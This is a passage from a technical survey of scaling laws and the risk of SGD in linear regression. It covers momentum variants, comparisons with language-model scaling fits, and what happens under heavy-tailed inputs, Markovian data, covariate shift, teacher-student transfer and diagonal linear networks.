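Paquette and colleagues prove these exponents for the deterministic equivalent of the random-feature model. Their evidence that this equivalent is accurate enough for SGD itself comes from simulations. On the boundary between Phases II and III, with models of 200 to 12,800 weights, the measured risk exponent was 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643, and the best model size grew as C^0.51 to C^0.53, compared with a predicted C^0.5. Some exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could simulate in a day on one GPU, so a power law fitted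 to small models can mislead. With noisy labels, the laws hold only until label noise becomes the main source of error.

Later work studies other ways of training the same model, including the optimal learning-rate schedules described earlier, momentum, and updates that use only the sign of each gradient component (*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, 2026). Ferbach, Everett and colleagues proved in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) that ordinary momentum leaves the exponents unchanged. Their method, in which the influence of past gradients depends on model size or training time, improves the exponents for a > 1. In its best form, N steps achieve almost as much as N^(2−1/a) steps of SGD. For a = b = 2, the unlearned signal then falls almost as N^(−0.75) instead of N^(−0.5). This gain requires noise-free labels, since N^(−0.5) is the minimax rate for this class when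 the labels are noisy.

*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) studies one-pass SGD that starts from a ridge solution fitted to related data. This method reaches the same scaling exponent as optimally tuned ridge regression, and no method can achieve a better one. The saturation of ridge regression doesn't matter in this setting because variance dominates the error.

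### Evidence from real networks

The linear law has the same form as the one fitted to language models, but comparing exponents is only a weak test of it. Lin and colleagues quote two fits to the same kind of language-model data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, while Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated 0.35 and 0.37. Setting a = b = 1.34 in the linear law gives 0.34 and 0.25, close to the first pair. No value of a above 1 gives the second pair, because the law's data exponent is always smaller than its model-size exponent. Since a is chosen to match the estimates, even a good match is little evidence for the law unless someone measures the spectrum separately.

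Lin and colleagues argue that the variance stays hidden because language models usually train on each example only once or a few times. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the simple law fails when models train on the same data for several epochs. That finding fits the theory, though repeated data could also break the law for other reasons.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing model size and data in equal proportion as the compute budget grows, which agrees with M proportional to √C. The theory predicts this scaling in Phase III and some phases with a < 1, but in Phase Ia with a > 1 it predicts that the data should grow faster than the model. Using the agreement as evidence would require knowing which phase describes language data.

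Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a better optimiser changes the exponent. Ferbach and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on text. As the linear model predicts, their momentum method had a larger exponent than SGD, while ordinary momentum had the same exponent as SGD. But in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), three optimisers for language models all had an exponent of about 0.05 in compute. Two of them reached the same loss as the standard optimiser, AdamW, with 1.55 and 2.01 times less compute, so only the constant changed. These fits use the total loss, including its unavoidable part, so 0.05 isn't comparable with the exponents for excess risk. The distinction between constant and exponent matters for forecasts because, as *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out,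 a better constant saves a fixed proportion of compute, whereas a better exponent saves more as models grow.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) provides the most practical test. It extends the linear model to training data from several domains, each with its own power laws, and derives a formula from it. The paper fits this formula to real training runs and uses it to choose the proportions of the domains for a language model. On Pile-CC, a collection of web text, the resulting model had a lower test loss than one trained on a mixture chosen with an earlier empirical formula. This supports the form of the law, but because the constants were fitted, it doesn't show that the network learns as linear regression does.

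## Data, test conditions and models outside the assumptions

The theorems on one-pass SGD assume inputs with controlled fourth moments, independent examples, and test data from the training distribution. The matching lower bounds also assume that the linear model is correct. Some of these assumptions only make the proofs easier, while others exclude problems on which SGD behaves differently.

### Inputs that violate the fourth-moment condition

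One-hot inputs are the simplest violation. With probability λ_i, feature i is 1 and all the others are 0, so H is diagonal with entries λ_i. Setting A = v_iv_iᵀ in the condition E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] ≼ α tr(HA)H gives λ_i in position i on the left and αλ_i² on the right, so α must be at least 1/λ_i. With infinitely many features, no finite α works. With 2,000 features and probabilities proportional to i⁻², α must be at least about 6.6 million, and the theory would allow only step sizes below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Yet SGD is stable here up to γ = 2, because each example multiplies the error in one weight by 1 − γ and leaves the others unchanged.

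The variance bound survives, because one-hot inputs all have length 1 and so satisfy the weaker inequality E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] ≼ R²H with R² = 1. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* proves its variance bound under the same weaker condition. Only the bias proof fails, and Zou and colleagues conjecture that a modified proof would work under

E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] ≼ a tr(HA)H + bλ₁ H^(1/2)AH^(1/2).

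They give a = 0 and b = 1 as the values for one-hot inputs. A direct check shows that b must instead be 1/λ₁ and that A must be diagonal in the eigenvector basis of H, in which case the two sides are equal. The restriction on A should be harmless, since Zou and colleagues say that their proof can be adapted to matrices A that commute with H. The separate proof used in the comparison with ridge regression covers one-hot inputs without this conjecture.

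Even the full fourth-moment conditions don't determine the risk of tail averaging. Zhao and colleagues use a one-feature example to show that matching upper and lower bounds require either a limit on the feedback from scattered error or knowledge of B_s, the error matrix at the start of averaging.

Heavy-tailed inputs cause a more serious failure. With one feature of variance λ and no label noise, each step multiplies the expected squared error by

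1 − 2γλ + γ²E[x⁴].

With a single input of variance λ = 1, SGD is stable for step sizes γ up to 2/3 if the input is Gaussian, but up to 2/9 if it follows a scaled Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is 9. With four degrees of freedom, the fourth moment is infinite, and so is the expected squared error after a single step, however small γ is. Most runs may still converge, because the infinite average comes from rare, enormous inputs. Dividing each step by ‖x‖² removes the instability, but it gives less weight to inputs with large norms, which changes the coefficients being estimated if the linear model is wrong.

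### Dependent examples

The recursions for B_t and C_t assume that each new input is independent of the current weights. This fails when the inputs come from a Markov chain, because each input depends on the previous one. Bresler, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, proved that the problem itself becomes harder, with lower bounds that depend on the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps until its state is almost independent of where it started. Up to logarithmic factors, the best worst-case method runs SGD on one example per mixing time and discards the rest. With a mixing time of 100, it uses about 100 of every 10,000 examples. Constant-step SGD on all the examples is strictly worse in the worst case, although it is minimax optimal for independent data.

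Dependence can also move the point around which SGD settles. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) shows that this doesn't happen when the linear model is correct and the label noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs. This is because the bias process dies out and the variance process, given the inputs, is a weighted sum of the noises, so its mean is zero.

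When the linear model is wrong, correlation between successive inputs shifts the average weight away from w*. Take the earlier example y = x³ with standard Gaussian x, where w* = 3, and let successive inputs have correlation ½. To first order in the step size γ, the average weight settles at 3 − 2γ. Averaging more iterates doesn't reduce this error, but a smaller step size does.

### When the linear model is wrong

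Zou and colleagues' upper bounds still hold when the linear model is wrong, as long as σ² is finite. Their lower bounds can fail in that case because they require independent Gaussian noise.

First, σ² is then the noise level in the noisiest direction. If only one of 1,000 equally likely one-hot features has noisy labels, a lower bound of the same form would far exceed the true variance error.

Second, the excess risk need not equal bias plus variance. In the cubic example with independent inputs, one step from w₀ = 0 gave a positive cross term of 0.18. Starting from w₀ = 6, at the same distance from w*, changes its sign. The excess risk is then 3.765, below the sum of bias and variance, 3.945. In general we know only that

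excess risk ≥ (√bias − √variance)²,

which says little when the two errors are similar in size.

Omitting features doesn't cause this problem if all the features are jointly Gaussian. The part of the omitted signal that the remaining features can't predict is then independent of them, so it acts as ordinary label noise.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

The SGD bounds limit the excess risk averaged over datasets, while the bounds for ridge regression and GD hold with high probability over the dataset. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Least squares on d Gaussian features with N = d + 1 examples has infinite expected excess risk, although the excess risk is finite on almost every dataset.

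If the expected excess risk is ε, Markov's inequality implies that the excess risk is at most 10ε with probability at least 0.9 and at most 100ε with probability at least 0.99. Comparisons up to constant factors therefore still make sense at a fixed confidence level. At a confidence level of 1 − 1/N, however, the bound grows to Nε.

Gaussian inputs are unbounded, which makes it harder to prove better bounds for constant-step SGD. With one feature of variance 1 and step size γ = 0.1, the average of |1 − γx²|^p exceeds 1 from p = 18 upwards, so those moments of the error grow without limit during a run. The probability of a very large error then falls only as a power of its size. At this step size the power is so high that this hardly matters in practice, but the power drops as γ grows.

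### Test data with a different covariance

If the training inputs have covariance G and the test inputs have covariance H, the only change to the exact equations of Paquette and colleagues is that the risk is computed with H, because training doesn't depend on the test data. Whether that risk is low depends on how the spectra of G and H align.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, bound the excess risk on the test distribution, which they call the target domain. They run one-pass SGD with a halving step size on M source examples and assume that the same w* is optimal for both distributions. Suppose that G and H share their eigenvectors, let g_i be the source eigenvalue along v_i, and write M for M/log M. The variance is then of order σ²D_G/M, with

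D_G = Σ_{g_i ≥ 1/(γM)} λ_i/g_i + (γM)² Σ_{g_i < 1/(γM)} λ_ig_i.

The source data determine how accurately SGD learns a weight, and the test data determine how much an error in that weight adds to the test error. If a direction has variance 1 in the test data but 0.01 in the source data, it counts as 100 head directions in D_G once SGD has learned it. SGD also needs 100 times as many steps to learn it as it would if it trained on data from the test distribution. When G = H, D_G is the ordinary effective dimension D.

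The source and target data need to share the directions that SGD would learn from N target examples. If λ_i/g_i is bounded along all of these directions and the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, about N² source examples are enough to match N target examples, up to constants. The square comes from the worst case, in which D_G can be as large as γM tr(H), since each direction adds at most γMλ_i. When γM is of order N, M must then be of order N²/D to reduce σ²D_G/M to the supervised variance σ²D/N.

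Finetuning, which continues SGD on a few target examples, weakens the requirement on the source data. It quickly corrects errors along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, so the source data only have to cover the middle directions. SGD could learn these directions from N target examples, but not from the smaller finetuning set.

A simulation with 200 features tested a mismatch between the source and target covariance spectra. The target eigenvalues λ_i were i^(−1.5). The source eigenvalues g_i were i⁻², but with the order of the first k reversed, which makes the largest ratio λ_i/g_i equal to k².

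| k | Largest ratio λ_i/g_i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | source data alone matched training on target data |
| 10 | 100 | source data alone fell short, but a little finetuning closed the gap |
| 20 | 400 | finetuning needed nearly as many target examples as training from scratch |

Wu and colleagues also construct a problem on which combining the two datasets reduces the number of examples needed by a power of the desired risk ε. Target data alone require at least order ε^(−1.5) examples and source data alone ε⁻², whereas about ε⁻¹ of each is enough together, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the saving over target data alone is a factor of 100 before logarithms, but the finetuning sample size also includes a factor of log²(1/ε), which is 85.

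The assumption that both domains share the same w* can fail even if y depends on x in the same way in both. For y = x³ and Gaussian x, the best linear weight is three times the variance of x. The best weight is therefore 3 for source inputs with variance 1 and 12 for target inputs with variance 4, and no amount of source data corrects this difference.

### Transfer between models with different features

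A related question arises when one model learns from another. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, train a teacher by SGD on N noisy labels and then a student on the teacher's predictions. Both see the same inputs, but they use different features. Let Π_S and Π_T project onto the directions that the student and the teacher can represent, in a basis of uncorrelated functions with variance 1. With unlimited data, copying the teacher is as good as learning from true labels exactly when

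Π_S(I − Π_T)w* = 0.

Otherwise the student has a permanent extra error equal to half the squared length of the left-hand side. For example, suppose the target has weight 1 on each of three basis functions, the teacher represents the first two, and the student represents the last two. A student that copies the teacher doesn't learn the third function, which adds 0.5 to its risk. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a small but positive g_i only slows learning.

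If the teacher can represent everything the student needs, the student can gain from the teacher's faster learning. Suppose the teacher's eigenvalues are i⁻², the student's are i⁻³, and the target has weights of similar size along all the teacher's eigenvectors. Learning directly from N labels, the student reaches a risk of order N^(−1/3). With unlimited inputs labelled by the teacher, it reaches N^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, because the teacher's cut-off now determines how much signal is available. At N = 10,000, this risk is about 4.6 times lower, ignoring constants.

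A student can also beat a noisy teacher if the signal lies in only a few directions. The student learns those directions first, and stopping early keeps it from copying most of the teacher's errors in the other directions.

### Gradient noise in diagonal linear networks

In linear regression, if SGD starts from zero and converges to an exact fit, it ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, just as GD does, so gradient noise doesn't affect the solution. The noise does affect it when each weight is a product of parameters.

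A diagonal linear network predicts ⟨β, x⟩ but trains two parameters per weight, for example β_i = p_i² − q_i², with p_i = q_i = α at the start (this α is not the fourth-moment constant). Let h_i be the current gradient with respect to β_i. With a suitably scaled loss, one step multiplies p_i by 1 − γh_i and q_i by 1 + γh_i, so their product changes by the factor

1 − γ²h_i².

Gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, keeps p_iq_i at α². It converges to the interpolator that minimises a function of β determined by α. For large α this function behaves like the squared length of β, and for small α like Σ_i|β_i|, which favours solutions with many zero weights. Finite steps shrink p_iq_i and so have the same effect as a smaller α. Gradient noise strengthens this effect, because the average squared gradient of single examples is larger than the square of the average gradient.

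Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this for a continuous-time model of SGD on noise-free data. With high probability, for small enough γ, the model converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from

α_i = α exp(−γĤ_ii ∫₀^∞ L̂_s ds),

where L̂_s is the training error at time s. Slower training thus makes the solution sparser. In simulations with 40 examples, 100 features and five non-zero weights, SGD predicted better than GD. GD started from the calculated α_i ended at about the same solution as SGD. The advantage depends on the target being sparse.

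Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the result to SGD and GD with finite steps, and found that large steps help SGD but can harm GD. The effect depends on which α_i shrink. One of their settings has 20 examples and 30 uncorrelated Gaussian features, three of which matter. If the weights on those three equal 1, the initial squared gradient of SGD averages 5 on the relevant features and 3 on the others, so all the α_i shrink at similar rates. For GD the averages are 1.2 and 0.15. GD therefore shrinks α_i mainly on the relevant features, which penalises the weights that matter. The early gradients determined the final pattern in simulations, but this is not a theorem.

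*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training curve of one-pass SGD at step sizes that don't shrink to zero, for Gaussian inputs with a diagonal covariance. As the number of features d grows, the risk and the curvature of the loss approach deterministic curves, with an error below a negative power of d. The speed at which β_i changes depends on the current p_i and q_i, so the Volterra equation for linear regression is no longer enough. The paper replaces it with a partial integro-differential equation that tracks p_i and q_i together with the target and the covariance.

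The theorem assumes that the parameters stay bounded. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues verify this for small step sizes when all features and all target weights are equal. Their main theorems do not address sparsity, and one-pass SGD has no fixed training set, so there are no interpolators of one to select among. The result therefore complements the earlier ones but does not extend their claim about sparse solutions to high dimensions.

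### Networks close to their linearisation

Very wide neural networks can train almost like linear models. Wu and colleagues rely on this similarity in their analysis of teachers and students, and cite evidence that language models behave approximately this way during fine-tuning. The gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training then take the place of the inputs x, and H is the second-moment matrix of those gradients.

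As long as these features stay fixed, the cut-off 1/(γN), the split into bias and variance, and the effective dimension still apply. The upper bounds also require the new features to satisfy the fourth-moment condition, which Gaussian inputs don't guarantee. The lower bounds don't automatically apply, because the true function may not be linear in these features.

A diagonal network shows where the approximation stops working. Its coefficients are β_i = u_iv_i, with u_i = √2α and v_i = 0 at the start. At first u_i barely changes, so it acts as a fixed scale on feature i. Gradient flow preserves u_i² − v_i², so with α = 10, reaching β_i = 1 changes u_i by about 0.001 per cent, and the linear theory applies. In this regime Pesme and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that SGD and gradient flow reach the same solution.

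With α = 0.1, u_i grows from 0.14 to about 1.0, so the effective eigenvalue λ_iu_i² rises roughly fiftyfold along the features the network is learning. A cut-off index computed from the initial spectrum would miss directions that become easy to learn during training, and the linear theory cannot predict which ones.
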